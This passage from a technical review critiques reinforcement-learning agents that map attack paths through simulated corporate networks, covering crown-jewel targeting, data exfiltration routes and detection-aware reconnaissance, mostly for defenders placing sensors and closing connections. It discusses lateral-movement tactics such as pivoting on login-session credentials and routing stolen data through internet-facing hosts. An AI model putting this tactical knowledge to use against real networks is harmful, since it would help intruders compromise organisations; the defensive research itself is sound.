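A company that ranks machines by the harm their failure would do will rank a print server low, but its connections to other machines can make it useful to an intruder. Gangupantulu and colleagues argue that real attackers often take indirect routes through such machines, and that an analysis which assumes direct routes will underrate the machines' importance. They say login systems, shared folders and internet access can matter for the same reason. They cite no break-in through a print server, but their argument depends only on the connections existing.

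Calculating a machine's importance instead of asking experts may not fix this. *VulRG* (2025) derives criticality from the dependencies between services, such as a web server's reliance on an application server. In the invented firm, the print server depends on the payroll database for its payslips, but the database doesn't depend on the print server. Scoring by dependencies could therefore raise the database's criticality but not that of the print server next to it.

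### The two-hop method

People choose the jewels, using what they know about the network. In this study the jewels were either Linux objects, such as a wireless server, or objects in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing the users, computers and permissions in a company network. The rest of the method runs as follows:

1. A program lists every vertex within two hops of the jewel.
2. It finds the entry points from which an attacker could reach that neighbourhood.
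3. For each pair of entry point and nearby vertex, it trains a DQN agent until the total reward settles.
4. It stores the best path that each agent has learned.
5. The researchers analyse the stored paths with statistics and by eye.

This takes a lot of training. The study's largest graph had 1,617 vertices and 4,331 edges, or about 2.7 incoming edges per vertex. If the edges were spread evenly, around ten vertices would lie within two hops of a jewel. With 20 entry points, one jewel would then require 200 agents. If each agent needed the 850,000 steps of the firewall study, training them all would take 170 million steps. Gangupantulu and colleagues do not report how many agents they trained.

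A bigger difficulty is that the print-server example counts hops between machines, while the method counts them between vertices. Hu and colleagues' path across three machines had 15 vertices. At that spacing, two hops back from the jewel may not reach the next machine, in which case the print server would fall outside the neighbourhood that the method was meant to search.

The agents stop once they reach a vertex near the crown jewel. Each of these vertices earns the same 100 points, however hard the final step to the jewel is, so the method measures how well an intruder can get close and leaves the analyst to work out the last part of the attack.

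### How the paths are ranked

Gangupantulu and colleagues prefer paths with few hops, which they call quiet or low-footprint, and high total reward, which they read as efficient use of exploits. The best entry point or final node is the one with the fewest hops and the highest reward, but these criteria can conflict. If one entry point needs 10 hops and earns 150 points, and another needs 14 and earns 190, the choice depends on how many points a hop is worth, and the researchers give no rule for deciding that.

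The depth-first rewards make such conflicts likely because longer depth-first paths earn more, with 300 points for following a five-step path and 550 for a ten-step path. Each pair of entry point and destination has its own depth-first path, so any difference in reward between two entry points partly reflects the lengths of those paths. A high total reward is therefore weak evidence of efficiency.

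### Five crown jewels

The experiment covered five jewels. Two of them, an object in the core subnet and a mail server in any subnet, are really categories, and it is unclear which vertices the researchers used for them. Their results, with the labels put into words, were:

| Crown jewel | Best entry point | Best final node | Most visited node |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer | Attack on a user of that same computer | Rule about one user's active session | Rule: exploit an active session |
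| A second computer | Attack on a user of that same computer | Attack on another user of that same computer | Rule: exploit an active session |
| The administrators' group | One user's active session | Attack on a user of a computer | Rule: users with active login sessions |
| An object in the core subnet | Attack on a machine | Full control of a cloud-connection system | Rule: exploit an active session |
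| A mail server | Attack on a user of a computer | Attack on a user or machine | Rule: users with active login sessions |

For the first two jewels, the best entry point is on the jewel itself. An intruder who can attack a user of the target computer has already reached it, or nearly so, and a defender learns little from such a route about how anyone would get in. For the second jewel, the final node is also on the same computer, as one would expect if two hops often stay on the same machine.

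The researchers say in their conclusion that the method found hosts from which an intruder could compromise several crown jewels, but their table doesn't show any. In the table, each jewel has a different entry point and final node, and only the session rules recur.

The table contains no hop counts, rewards or numbers of visits, so readers can't tell how much better the best entry point was than the others. The paper also reports no repeated training runs and no comparison with human testers or a simpler method. Ordinary graph search would have been a suitable simpler method, since it is guaranteed to find a path with the fewest hops when the whole graph is known. The paper shows that its method runs on a graph of this size and produces plausible-looking output, but not whether that output is better than what an analyst could get with less effort.

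### Login sessions as pivots

The clearest pattern is that every entry in the last column is a rule about login sessions. When someone logs in to a Windows computer, the computer often keeps credentials that let it act on that person's behalf. An intruder who controls the computer may be able to use those credentials on every other machine where that person has rights. If the person is an administrator, controlling one ordinary workstation can give the intruder access to much of the network.

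Dunagan, Zheng and Simon had described this long before in *Heat-ray* (2009), calling it an identity snowball attack. They analysed an organisation with several hundred thousand users and machines, and calculated that changes to permissions and login habits could cut by 96% the number of machines from which an attacker could launch a large-scale attack. One change was to have powerful accounts log in only to a few secure machines.

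Powell (2019), in *The epidemiology of lateral movement*, studied a real Windows network where administrators' sessions had left usable credentials on only about 10% of systems. When Powell added those sessions to a map of who could administer which machine, the number of connections rose from 8,747 to 547,334, and the average number of systems reachable from a starting point rose from 2.9 to 373.

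The agents' use of sessions agrees with these figures, so the finding is believable but unsurprising. The result also depends on the researchers having included Active Directory data on sessions in the graph, because an agent can only use the kinds of step that its graph contains.

### Few hops are not the same as quiet

Gangupantulu and colleagues suggest that the preference for sessions illustrates how attackers move "while not triggering deployed countermeasures". Their model can't support that, because it contains nothing that detects an attacker. Counting hops does have some merit as a substitute, since every attempt is a chance to be noticed. If dᵢ is the chance of detection at step i, and the steps are independent, the chance of going unnoticed over n steps is

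(1 − d₁)(1 − d₂) … (1 − dₙ)

The shortest path is the least likely to be detected when every step carries the same risk of detection, but a longer path may be safer when the risks differ. A path of four steps with a 30% risk each has a 24% chance of going unnoticed, while a path of ten steps with a 5% risk each has a 60% chance. Hops that are only steps of reasoning produce no network activity.

Later models include detection explicitly. In *Co-Evolutionary Defence of Active Directory Attack Graphs via GNN-Approximated Dynamic Programming* (2025), every edge has its own probabilities of success, failure and detection, and detection ends the attack. In CJA-RL, a failed attempt carries no risk of detection.

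### Where to put a sensor

The 2021 paper recommends that defenders place sensors at the most visited nodes and consider what proportion of paths use them. But the most visited nodes are rules, and a sensor can't be installed on a rule. "Exploit an active session", for example, doesn't name a computer or a user. If the count covers every use of that rule, a hundred different sessions used once each would give the same total as one session used a hundred times. A single session used repeatedly would point to a particular machine, while many different sessions would only suggest watching administrators' logins in general.

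Powell's earlier method produced something closer to a list of machines. Without any learning, it identified "gatekeepers", systems that lie on many of the shortest paths to a target. About 230 systems could reach at least one of 16 highly privileged sessions, and seven of them stood out as gatekeepers. A mail server had five gatekeepers when the model ignored detection, but only two when each move carried a 10% chance of detection, because long routes then counted for less. Powell recommends the version with detection to defenders who can watch only a few machines, one or two hops from the target, which is the same distance as in CJA-RL but counted in machines.

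A short list matters because alarms about logins are often false. According to *On fair and realistic performance evaluations for graph-based lateral movement detectors* (2026), software that looks for unusual movement between machines tends to flag rare but legitimate behaviour. For example, an administrator who logs in to an unfamiliar workstation to repair it looks much like an intruder.

Sessions also start and end, but the attack graph is a snapshot of a single moment. Ngo (2026), in *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening*, analysed 102 days of logins at one organisation, where 270 users and 338 computers produced 14,249 sessions. Ngo also simulated a network whose sessions switched on and off, and placed decoys in it, which are fake or monitored machines that catch any attacker who touches them. Attackers who couldn't recognise the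 decoys succeeded 80% of the time when placement was based on a single snapshot, compared with 73% under the best plan based on many snapshots. A sensor placed for one session could lose its value within hours, although the general advice to watch privileged logins would still apply.

Another of Ngo's experiments tests whether defenders should simply put decoys on the busiest nodes. On six synthetic networks, repeatedly placing a decoy on the node crossed by the largest number of shortest paths came within about one percentage point of the best possible placement. But these attackers followed shortest paths and couldn't see decoys. Against attackers who could see and avoid them, ten decoys could not cut off any entry point on the largest network, which had 137,315 vertices. CJA-RL's visit counts have the same weakness, because they describe the routes agents take when nobody is trying to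 stop them.

How defenders respond to an alarm also matters. In the *Perry* (2025) experiments, fixed decoys mostly delayed attackers, whereas defences that reacted to events could find attackers and remove them.

### What a ranking can tell an analyst

Security products now commonly rank choke points, generally without reinforcement learning. According to Ngo, the makers of BloodHound, a widely used program for mapping Active Directory, score a connection by how many accounts and machines can use it to reach the most privileged systems. Two open-source tools instead count the shortest paths through each connection. Microsoft's training page *Identify attack paths and choke points* describes a choke-point view in the company's security portal. The view is still in preview, and its risk levels reflect how critical the target is, among other factors.

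Newer research also makes the choice of target systems more systematic. *Towards Efficient Attack Tree Generation from Attack Graphs for Unobservable Target Analysis* (2026) ranks likely targets by how easily an attacker can reach them, how central they are and how important the organisation considers them. In its worked example, these factors make up 20%, 30% and 50% of the score. The weights are illustrative and half the score still comes from human judgement, but anyone who disagrees with a weight can change it and see whether the ranking changes.

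Analysts can test a ranking of critical nodes by checking whether it changes under a different method. *AI-Based Vulnerability Assessment Capability and Cyber Attack Graph Analysis* (2026) compares two ways of scoring vulnerabilities and finds the same three nodes at the top under both, partly because they are close to where the attack starts. *Integrating Network and Attack Graphs for Service-Centric Impact Analysis* (2025) reanalyses a graph from earlier research and broadly agrees about the most critical nodes, but in one case it favours stopping the attack a step earlier. If CJA-RL's entry points stayed the same under different rewards and repeated training, an analyst would have more reason to trust them.

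Both papers also measure how much the expected damage falls when defenders fix a given weakness, which a count of visits cannot show. In the invented firm, an agent starting from the web server would normally go through the print server, so the print server would rank first. But if the firm secured it completely, the intruder could still reach the payroll database through the workstation and the backup server, with only one extra step. The print server would deserve attention, and an analyst would still have to check which routes remain open after fixing it.

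## How do agents find the paths by which stolen data could leave?

A route into a network doesn't always work in reverse, because firewalls often allow connections in one direction only. In the invented firm, the payroll database and the backup server can open connections only to each other, so an intruder on the database would have to send the salary records back through machines already taken over on the way in. Cody and colleagues argue that most organisations concentrate on keeping intruders out, which leaves gaps in their defences against data leaving.

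### Carrying out the steps or mapping the paths

*Automating post-exploitation with deep reinforcement learning* (Maeda and Mimura, 2021) applied reinforcement learning to post-exploitation, which covers everything an attacker does after gaining control of a first machine. Little earlier research had done this. Each action ran one module of an existing attack toolkit, and the agent's state consisted of ten entries, such as the type of account it had compromised. A2C gained reward more efficiently than two older algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA. In a test network, the trained A2C agent obtained administrator rights on the domain controller, the server that manages accounts in a Windows network.

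Maeda and Mimura report that their agent gained control of the domain controller, but Cody and colleagues describe the work as exfiltration. *Automating Privilege Escalation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes it as lateral movement, meaning that the agent spreads from one machine to others.

Cody and colleagues had three objections to the approach. The ten entries describe the attacker's progress but not the network's structure, so an analyst cannot tie the agent's decisions to particular machines. The method does not use MulVAL or CVSS, and its output is hard to read as a path with a given level of risk. The objection about MulVAL and CVSS is weak, since their own experiment used a network that an expert laid out by hand, but the other two explain why they chose to find paths instead. Knowing only that an agent succeeded does not show a defender which connection to close.

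Cody and colleagues' design makes an agent harder to transfer to another network, because the state includes each host's address and the actions target particular hosts. A state that counts compromised machines looks the same on any network. In *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, Ondřej, Shin and colleagues (2026) trained exfiltration agents on five versions of an 11-host network that differed only in their addresses, then tested them on a sixth. Agents that relied on addresses failed on the new version, while an agent that described hosts by their role transferred much better. Cody and colleagues' 2022 agent would probably have to be retrained whenever the network changed. That is tolerable for a tool that maps one company at a time, but less so if the company keeps rearranging its machines.

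Other work has continued to automate the steps themselves. *Raijū* (Pham, Do Hoang and colleagues, 2023) used A2C and PPO agents for post-exploitation. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from 2025, used standard testing tools to exfiltrate all the simulated personal data in a replica of the Equifax breach.

### Removing one exit at a time

The 2022 algorithm takes one starting host, where the stolen data is, and a set of exits, which are hosts connected to the internet. It then works as follows:

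1. Train an agent that succeeds by reaching any of the exits.
2. Store the path it has learned, which should lead to the exit with the highest expected reward.
3. Remove that exit from the set of goals.
4. Train again, and repeat until there are as many paths as the analyst wants.

Cody and colleagues present this as a way to avoid training an agent for every exit and ranking the results. It would save a lot of work if an analyst wanted the best three exits out of fifty. In their experiment, they looked for three paths and had three exits, so they needed three rounds of training either way.

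The procedure ranks exits rather than paths, so if the two best routes lead to the same exit, the analyst learns about only one of them, and blocking that route could leave the other open. A removed exit stays in the network as an ordinary host, so a later path can pass through it, even though an intruder who already controls a machine with an internet connection would have little reason to move on to another.

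### Two agents instead of one

DQN probably failed to converge on this network of 26 hosts because it had so many actions to choose from. The host-based model offers six kinds of action on each host, or 156 possible actions at every step. In the firewall study, DQN coped with a graph of 955 vertices, but an average vertex had only about 2.5 outgoing edges.

Cody and colleagues used an architecture from *The Proposal of Double Agent Architecture using Actor-critic Algorithm for Penetration Testing* (Nguyen, Teerakanok and colleagues, 2021) that divides the work between two A2C agents. The structuring agent learns the network's structure. It sees which hosts are reachable and which it has already attacked, but not what services they run. It can scan a subnet, scan a host, or choose a host and hand over to the exploiting agent. The exploiting agent sees the details of that one host and either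 scans it further or picks a service to attack. Both agents learn from the resulting reward, so the structuring agent learns which hosts are worth choosing.

The division greatly reduces the number of options. With S subnets, H hosts and E exploitable services, a single agent has

S + H + H × E

actions, while the structuring agent has S + 2H. In the largest test, with 20 subnets, 1,024 hosts and 100 services, a single agent would choose among 103,444 actions. The structuring agent has 2,068, and the exploiting agent, working on one host at a time, has 101.

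Nguyen and colleagues measured what share of the machines holding sensitive information each method took over. DQN took over more than 90% on networks of fewer than 20 hosts but less than 20% at 50 hosts, which is consistent with its failure at 26 hosts. The double agent took over 81% with 1,024 hosts and five services, and more than 70% with 100 services. The strongest alternative, an A2C agent that groups similar actions together, scored 99% at 50 hosts but zero on the largest networks. The double agent scored only 70% at 50 hosts after 1,000 training episodes, because two agents learning at once converge more slowly. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator is highly abstract and that results on real machines could differ.

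On Cody and colleagues' 26-host network, a single A2C agent also converged, and faster than the double agent. Replacing DQN with A2C was therefore enough to make training work, and the second agent added little at this size. *No One Architecture Fits All* (2026) also suggests that dividing the work does little by itself. It compares 18 configurations of red-team agents that split work between levels. All of them took over hosts in every episode, and where they failed later depended on the simulated network, not on how they divided the work.

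### Nine paths out

The network had nine subnets and 39 sets of firewall rules. Its three exits were host 0 in subnets 1, 2 and 4. The agent started on host 0 in subnet 6 and earned 100 points for gaining full control of an exit. It trained for 4,000 episodes of at most 3,000 steps each.

Cody and colleagues ran the search at each of their three penalty scales: 0.7 (bold), 1.0 (neutral) and 1.3 (cautious). With three exits each, this produced nine paths, all from the double agent:

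| Rank | Penalty scale | Path | Steps | Reward | Vulnerability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.7 | (6, 0) → (3, 0) → (2, 0) | 12 | 57.8 | 5.8 |
| Best | 1.0 | (6, 0) → (3, 2) → (1, 0) | 11 | 62 | 5.8 |
| Best | 1.3 | (6, 0) → (3, 0) → (1, 0) | 5 | 68.3 | 4.8 |
| Second | 0.7 | (6, 0) → (3, 2) → (1, 0) | 19 | 46.9 | 7.8 |
| Second | 1.0 | (6, 0) → (3, 0) → (2, 0) | 16 | 24 | 7.7 |
| Second | 1.3 | (6, 0) → (3, 2) → (1, 0) | 19 | 33.1 | 4.8 |
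| Third | 0.7 | (6, 0) → (3, 0) → (1, 1) → (4, 0) | 15 | 41.3 | 6.2 |
| Third | 1.0 | (6, 0) → (3, 2) → (1, 0) → (4, 0) | 24 | 17 | 13.3 |
| Third | 1.3 | (6, 0) → (3, 2) → (1, 0) → (4, 0) | 22 | −6.1 | 11.1 |

The path lists only the hosts that mattered, while the steps include scans, failed attempts and detours. The last column is a proprietary score used much like CVSS. The same path can have different scores, as the route through (3, 2) to (1, 0) does in three entries, perhaps because the agents used different flaws on the same machines.

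In one row, the cautious agent's best and second paths both end at (1, 0), although the algorithm requires removing that exit before the agent searches for a second path. Exit (2, 0) never appears for this agent. Either the row contains a misprint or the researchers did not remove the exit.

### A higher reward under harsher penalties

The cautious agent's best path earned 68.3 points, more than the neutral agent's 62 and the bold agent's 57.8. This is the wrong way round. The three agents had the same network, starting host and exits, and differed only in how much each risky action cost. Suppose the penalties for the cautious agent's five steps add up to C before scaling. With a penalty scale of k, the same five steps would earn

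68.3 + (1.3 − k) × C

Every scan or exploit deducts at least 1 point, so C is at least 5. By taking the same actions as the cautious agent, the neutral agent could therefore have earned at least 69.8 points and the bold agent at least 71.3.

A second comparison has the same problem. The bold agent's second path followed the same route as the neutral agent's best path and had lower penalties, but it scored 46.9 points to the neutral agent's 62 because it took 19 steps instead of 11.

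The penalties seem to work as intended. The bold and cautious agents' second paths follow the same route in 19 steps each, and the bold agent earned 13.8 points more, exactly the difference that a total penalty of 23 points would produce at the two agents' penalty scales. The problem is more likely to be how well each agent searched.

One explanation is that the bold and neutral agents learned an adequate policy but not the best one. Cody and colleagues report that both architectures converged within 1,000 episodes, based on where the learning curves flattened. A flat curve shows that an agent has stopped improving, but not whether it has found the best path. As training goes on, an actor-critic agent tries unfamiliar actions less often, so an early preference for one route can become permanent.

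Luck may also explain the 68.3, because attack steps fail at random and the table reports the reward from each agent's best episode. If the five-step path needed two exploits with a 0.3 chance of success each, both would work on the first attempt only 9% of the time, and the 68.3 would mostly reflect luck. With a 0.9 chance each, both would work on the first attempt 81% of the time. But over 4,000 training episodes, the other agents should also have had plenty of lucky runs if they tried that route.

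Repeated training would help separate these explanations, but the table has only one result for each setting. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, it was still unclear which method was best after three training runs per method, differing only in their random numbers. Averaged over its tasks, the range of uncertainty shrank from about 90% with two runs to 40% with three and 22% with five. The differences between bold, neutral and cautious paths in the 2022 study may therefore have nothing to do with caution.

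### The misplaced key server

As a hidden test, the security expert who built the study's network also planted two misconfigurations without telling the other authors. Both were based on flaws that real attackers had used to steal data. The secrecy was useful because the other authors could not adjust the rewards to lead the agent to flaws they didn't know about.

The paper discusses one of the two misconfigurations, on host (3, 2), which ran a public-key infrastructure service. This service manages the cryptographic keys that machines and people use to prove their identity. It belongs in a protected subnet with other highly privileged systems, but the expert had placed it among ordinary business servers. Cody and colleagues report that (3, 2) was "the most traversed node" and conclude that the agent identified and exploited the misconfiguration. Earlier in the paper, they say that success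 would be a compelling example of human-like behaviour.

In their table, the key server is on five of the nine paths and its neighbour (3, 0) is on four. Exit (1, 0) is on six, so the key server appears most often only if exits are excluded. All nine paths begin with a move from (6, 0) to either the key server or (3, 0). If the agents chose between the two by coin toss for each path, the key server would be on five or more of the nine paths half the time.

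The count also depends on the doubtful rewards. If the cautious agent's five-step run earned the normal reward for the route through (3, 0) to (1, 0), the bold and neutral agents should have taken that route to (1, 0) too. If their paths to the other exits stayed the same, (3, 0) would then be on six paths and the key server on three.

Even a clear majority would leave some doubt about the cause, because the model doesn't mark services as misplaced, and the agent may have used (3, 2) because it was reachable and vulnerable, like its neighbour. It would have been more informative to move the key server back to its proper subnet and retrain the agents. If the paths had then become longer or less rewarding, the misconfiguration would have been the reason.

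An expert with experience of state-sponsored attacks also reviewed the results and found that they matched expectations. The expert expected attackers with different attitudes to risk to often share the same optimal path. In the table, the three agents' best paths are all different, although two agents share the second path and two share the third. The expert also expected a cautious agent to take very few steps when the whole network is exposed. This fits the cautious agent's five-step path but not its other two, which take 19 and 22 steps. A later review, *Tackling Cyberattacks through AI-based Reactive Systems* (2023), repeats the claim that the approach emulates human-like attacks, but the evidence for it is one expert's judgement and a margin of one path.

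### Adding a defender, a payload and a protocol

Nothing in the 2022 model could catch the attacker. *Catch Me If You Can* (2023) pits an exfiltration agent against a defender watching the entire network. The best version reached its goal in 70% of its attempts and remained undetected in 37%. The researchers set the chances of success and detection from expert knowledge, so the percentages describe their model, but they show that an agent can reach the exit much more often than it does so unnoticed.

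The 2022 model also ignored how much data the attacker wanted to move. Cody and colleagues considered this acceptable for a small but critical file. They thought adding data volume to the model would have negligible value at that stage, because backups and software updates also produce large transfers that set off alarms.

Rishu and colleagues added data transfer to the agent's task in October 2023. The agent has to gain control of an exit, establish a path to it, and send a payload of fixed size from the starting host in parts. A simulated firewall reacts to traffic, much like the one in the group's command-and-control study. If it detects the transfer, it isolates the host, and the agent loses the points it has gained there. The attacker also has a preferred protocol, on the theory that traffic resembling a company's normal business attracts less attention.

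Much of the resulting behaviour comes from people or from a fixed rule:

| Decision | Who or what makes it |
|---|---|
| Which protocol to prefer | The researchers, before training |
| Which host serves as the exit | The researchers, before training |
| Which hosts to scan and take over | The agent |
| Which of the available paths carries the data | A fixed rule |
| When to send, how fast, and when to wait | The agent |

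The rule chooses the shortest path on which every host runs the preferred protocol. If there is no such path, it chooses a short one that uses the protocol as much as possible. When the agent takes over another host, the rule checks for a better path. If there is one, the transfer switches to it and starts again from the beginning.

In the 56-host network, the agent began on (8, 2) and had to reach (2, 0). It first opened a path through (4, 2), which didn't run the preferred protocol. It later took over (6, 0) and (5, 1), which did, and the data went through them despite the extra host. Rishu and colleagues write that the agent chose the longer path, but by their own description the selection rule chose it after the agent had taken over the hosts that made it possible.

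The agent may not have been looking for a better path when it found the longer one. The reward for protocol coverage was 1,000 points multiplied by the share of hosts on the path that ran the protocol, so the longer path was worth only about 333 points more than one where two of three hosts ran it. Exploiting a host was worth 1,000 points, so the agent had good reason to keep taking over hosts whatever protocol they ran.

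The preferred protocol in this experiment was DHCP, which normally assigns addresses to machines and isn't designed to carry files. The model checks only whether the hosts run a protocol, not whether it is suited to carrying files.

### From 56 hosts to 1,444

Rishu and colleagues trained PPO agents in the double-agent arrangement, for 800 episodes on the small network and 1,000 on one with 1,444 hosts.

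| | 56 hosts | 1,444 hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean steps | 389 | 670 |
| Fewest and most steps | 229 and 582 | 427 and 9,493 |
| Mean reward | 9,298 | 8,252 |
| Standard deviation of reward | 1,618 | 3,898 |
| Lowest reward | 3,292 | −51,249 |
| Highest reward | 11,814 | 10,103 |

The large network has 26 times as many hosts as the small one, but the agent needed only 72% more steps on average. Rishu and colleagues conclude that the model scales, but the step count mostly reflects work other than finding a path. The published path in the large network has just one host between the start and the exit, and the payload is the same size in both experiments. After the researchers removed unnecessary actions from a run on the small network, ten main steps remained, so most of the several hundred steps in a typical run must have been spent sending data, waiting, or doing things that didn't matter.

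The large network was also a weaker test of the protocol preference. The one path described there used the preferred protocol throughout, so there was no shorter path to reject. The network has the same numbers of hosts and subnets as the one the group generated for its command-and-control study, which suggests they are the same network. If so, single-protocol paths may be easier to find in it than in a company's network, because it only allows subnets to communicate if they have services in common.

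The worst run earned −51,249 points. Together with the published mean and standard deviation, this puts a limit on how common such failures were. The run was 59,501 points below the mean, and by Cantelli's inequality the share of runs that far below it can be at most

3,898² / (3,898² + 59,501²) ≈ 1/234

The longest run lasted 9,493 steps and, if it was the same run, lost an average of 5.4 points per step. The agent seems to have wandered around the network, losing points for each action. Episodes ended only when the agent finished the transfer or the firewall isolated the starting host, whereas the 2022 study had cut them off at 3,000 steps.

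The significance of this run depends on when it took place. By the end of training, the average reward had risen to almost 12,000 on the small network and slightly above 10,000 on the large one, close to the highest rewards in the table and well above the means. The table's statistics may therefore cover all of training, including early episodes when the agent acted almost at random. If so, the worst run is weak evidence of how the finished agent performs. If the statistics describe the finished agent, as the paper's wording implies, it performed worse than its learning curve indicates and very occasionally got completely lost. An analyst could discard such a run from a simulator, but nearly 9,500 actions on a live network would be hard to overlook.

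The 2023 paper's conclusion states that the approach was "validated through identification of intentional network misconfigurations", but the paper describes no planted misconfigurations in either network. Nearly the same sentence appears in the conclusion of the 2022 paper, where it refers to the key server, so it may have been carried over by mistake. The evidence from hidden misconfigurations therefore remains the five paths out of nine.

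### Uses for defenders

Cody and colleagues propose that defenders use the paths to prioritize improvements to security controls, then retrain the agent after each change and treat the fall in its reward as a measure of reduced risk. They also suggest checking whether the agent's actions match those expected of an attacker with a given attitude to risk. Rishu and colleagues suggest checking which existing controls break or isolate the connections on a path, and turning the results into a task list for the security team. *Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Operations* (Rahman, Redino and colleagues, 2025), a book by members of the group, extends the idea to placing sensors where they would make an attacker more visible. The book also includes both exfiltration studies among its worked applications.

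The list of tasks is the easiest of these to justify. An analyst can check whether a proposed path exists by reading the firewall rules, and closing an unnecessary connection is worthwhile even if the agent ranked it wrongly.

Using the reward to measure risk requires training many agents. In the 2022 table, two agents followed the same route to the same exit, and the one with lower penalties scored 15.1 points less. If a company added a control and the reward fell by 15 points, it could not tell whether the control had made the attack harder or the agent had learned a worse policy the second time. It would have to compare the average rewards of many agents trained before and after the change, which neither study did.

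## How do agents explore a network while limiting the risk of detection?

In the crown-jewel and exfiltration studies, the agent had to reach a particular location in the network, whereas Huang and colleagues trained agents to collect information. They call the resulting path a surveillance detection route, a term that in espionage normally means a route taken to check whether one is being followed.

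### What spies mean by the term

*Terms & Definitions of Interest for Counterintelligence Professionals* (2014), a US glossary, defines a surveillance detection route as "a preplanned route used to determine if an individual is under surveillance." Barry Royden describes the practice in *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky* (2003), a CIA-published history of a Soviet engineer who spied for the agency. Before meeting Tolkachev, CIA officers in Moscow moved around the city as if on ordinary errands while checking whether the KGB was following them. They could never know in advance whether they would be under surveillance on a given day, so every communication plan needed alternative dates.

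An intelligence officer takes a surveillance detection route to find out whether anyone is watching, and calls off the meeting if someone is. Huang and colleagues' agent can't find this out, because nothing in the model monitors it. It also can't abandon an attempt, which ends only when the agent reaches its goal or has taken 3,000 steps.

"Reconnaissance route" would be a better name for the agent's route, though even that fits loosely. Huang and colleagues note that reconnaissance usually comes before an attack, whereas their agent begins inside the network and takes over more hosts as it explores.

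### The warm-up phase

The agent earns 1 point for each service it discovers and 100 points for discovering all the services on the target. It also incurs the service penalties from the exfiltration study, multiplied by the penalty scale.

What is new is a warm-up phase before training:

1. The agent explores for a set number of episodes without learning anything.
2. Whenever a scan brings a positive reward, the program marks that host as a candidate.
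3. In each subnet, the candidate with the highest reward becomes an extra goal, worth 100 points. One host per subnet is enough because controlling it reveals the services on the whole subnet.
4. Training then begins, and the agent has to gather information on all the extra goals as well as the target.

The warm-up is in effect a filter, and the penalty scale sets how strict it is. If one scan reveals all n services on a host, the reward for that scan is

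n − k × c

where k is the penalty scale and c is the penalty for a scan: 1, 3 or 5 points, depending on the category of service. A host can become a goal only if this number is positive, so it needs at least this many services:

| Penalty scale | Common or security services | Data services | Authentication services |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 10 | 16 |
| 5 | 6 | 16 | 26 |
| 11 | 12 | 34 | 56 |

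The agents found 207 services at scale 1, or about eight per host if the network had the same 26 hosts as in the exfiltration study. Such a host would pass the filter at scale 1 whatever its category, but would fail at scale 11 even if all its services were common.

The printed algorithm doesn't quite match the description. It never clears its list of candidates between subnets, so a subnet's best host is added to the goals only if it beats the best host from every earlier subnet. If the researchers' program worked the same way, some subnets were left out of the goals for reasons unrelated to their own risk.

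During the warm-up, the agent finds the safe areas of a network by scanning hosts, including risky ones, and the penalties it incurs don't count against the final route. Huang and colleagues say this imitates an experienced attacker's need to find safe areas, but an intruder on a real network would be exposed during this phase. The researchers also hid the network's defences from the agent to make the simulation realistic, but the agent had thousands of episodes in which to infer them from its penalties, while a real intruder who is caught can't start again.

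### Three targets and five penalty scales

The experiment used the same network framework as the exfiltration study, with different defences. The agent started on host (1, 0) and had one of three targets. Huang and colleagues ran penalty scales of 1, 3, 5 and 11 for every target, and 15 for two of them, though their table leaves out the results for 15:

| Target | Penalty scale | Services found | High-penalty hosts | Medium-penalty hosts | Low-penalty hosts |
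|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 1 | 207 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| (3, 1) | 3 | 166 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| (3, 1) | 5 | 102 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (3, 1) | 11 | 72 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (8, 2) | 1 | 207 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| (8, 2) | 3 | 166 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| (8, 2) | 5 | 134 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (8, 2) | 11 | 104 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| (9, 2) | 1 | 207 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| (9, 2) | 3 | 166 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| (9, 2) | 5 | 134 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| (9, 2) | 11 | 104 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

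As the scale rose from 1 to 11, the number of services fell from 207 to between 72 and 104, and the number of high-penalty hosts fell from two to one. Huang and colleagues conclude that the agent became more risk-averse.

The counts suggest that much of this happened before training. At scales 1 and 3, the agent found the same number of services whichever target it had. Between scales 5 and 11, the number fell by exactly 30 for every target, as one would expect if whole subnets dropped out of the list of goals during the warm-up. The researchers acknowledge that a higher scale leaves fewer extra goals and so limits exploration. At scale 1, the agent explored widely partly because its attempt wasn't complete until it had information on every extra goal. Isolating the effect of the penalties would require changing the scale while keeping the list of goals fixed, and the researchers report no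 such test.

The drop in high-penalty hosts is also smaller than it looks. One such host, (4, 0), was unavoidable on the way to the targets, so the agent could avoid only one, and it already did so at scale 3. Between scales 3 and 11, it gave up another 62 to 94 services and two or three low-penalty hosts, but encountered the same number of high-penalty hosts. The researchers' stated aim was to control the balance between services scanned and defences encountered. The agent found about 104 services per high-penalty host at scale 1 and 166 at scale 3. At scale 11, the figure fell back to 104 for two of the targets and to 72 for the third, so the most cautious agents in the table explored less than at scale 1 without being more efficient.

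### Where the text and the table disagree

The paper's discussion and table disagree about the agent's path to target (3, 1). According to the discussion, the agent at scale 3 took over two high-penalty hosts, (4, 0) and (3, 0), although it could have used the less risky (3, 2) instead of (3, 0). The table lists only one high-penalty host for that path. At scale 1, the discussion reports one high-penalty host and the table lists two. By the discussion's account, the more cautious agent, at scale 3, took the riskier path to this target.

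Part of this discrepancy may come from mixing up agents. The researchers trained a single A2C agent and two versions of the double agent, one using A2C and the other PPO. They report that the single agent took a riskier path to (3, 1) at scales 3 and 5, while the double agents took the expected path every time. The agent isn't named in the table. If the table describes a double agent and the discussion describes the single one, that would explain the difference at scale 3 but not the one at scale 1, where the single agent also took the expected path.

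Huang and colleagues infer that a simpler agent fails to find realistic paths even on a small network, but two settings are weak evidence for this. The single agent trained for 4,000 episodes and the double agents for 8,000, and the single agent did find the expected path at scales 1, 11 and 15. Because it failed only in the middle of the range, it may just have had an unlucky run, and the paper reports no repeated runs to check this.

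The result on training speed is clearer. The double agent converged in under 10 minutes with PPO, compared with more than 30 with A2C, and PPO needed far fewer episodes. The advantage held at all five penalty scales.

### Does a penalty scale describe an attacker?

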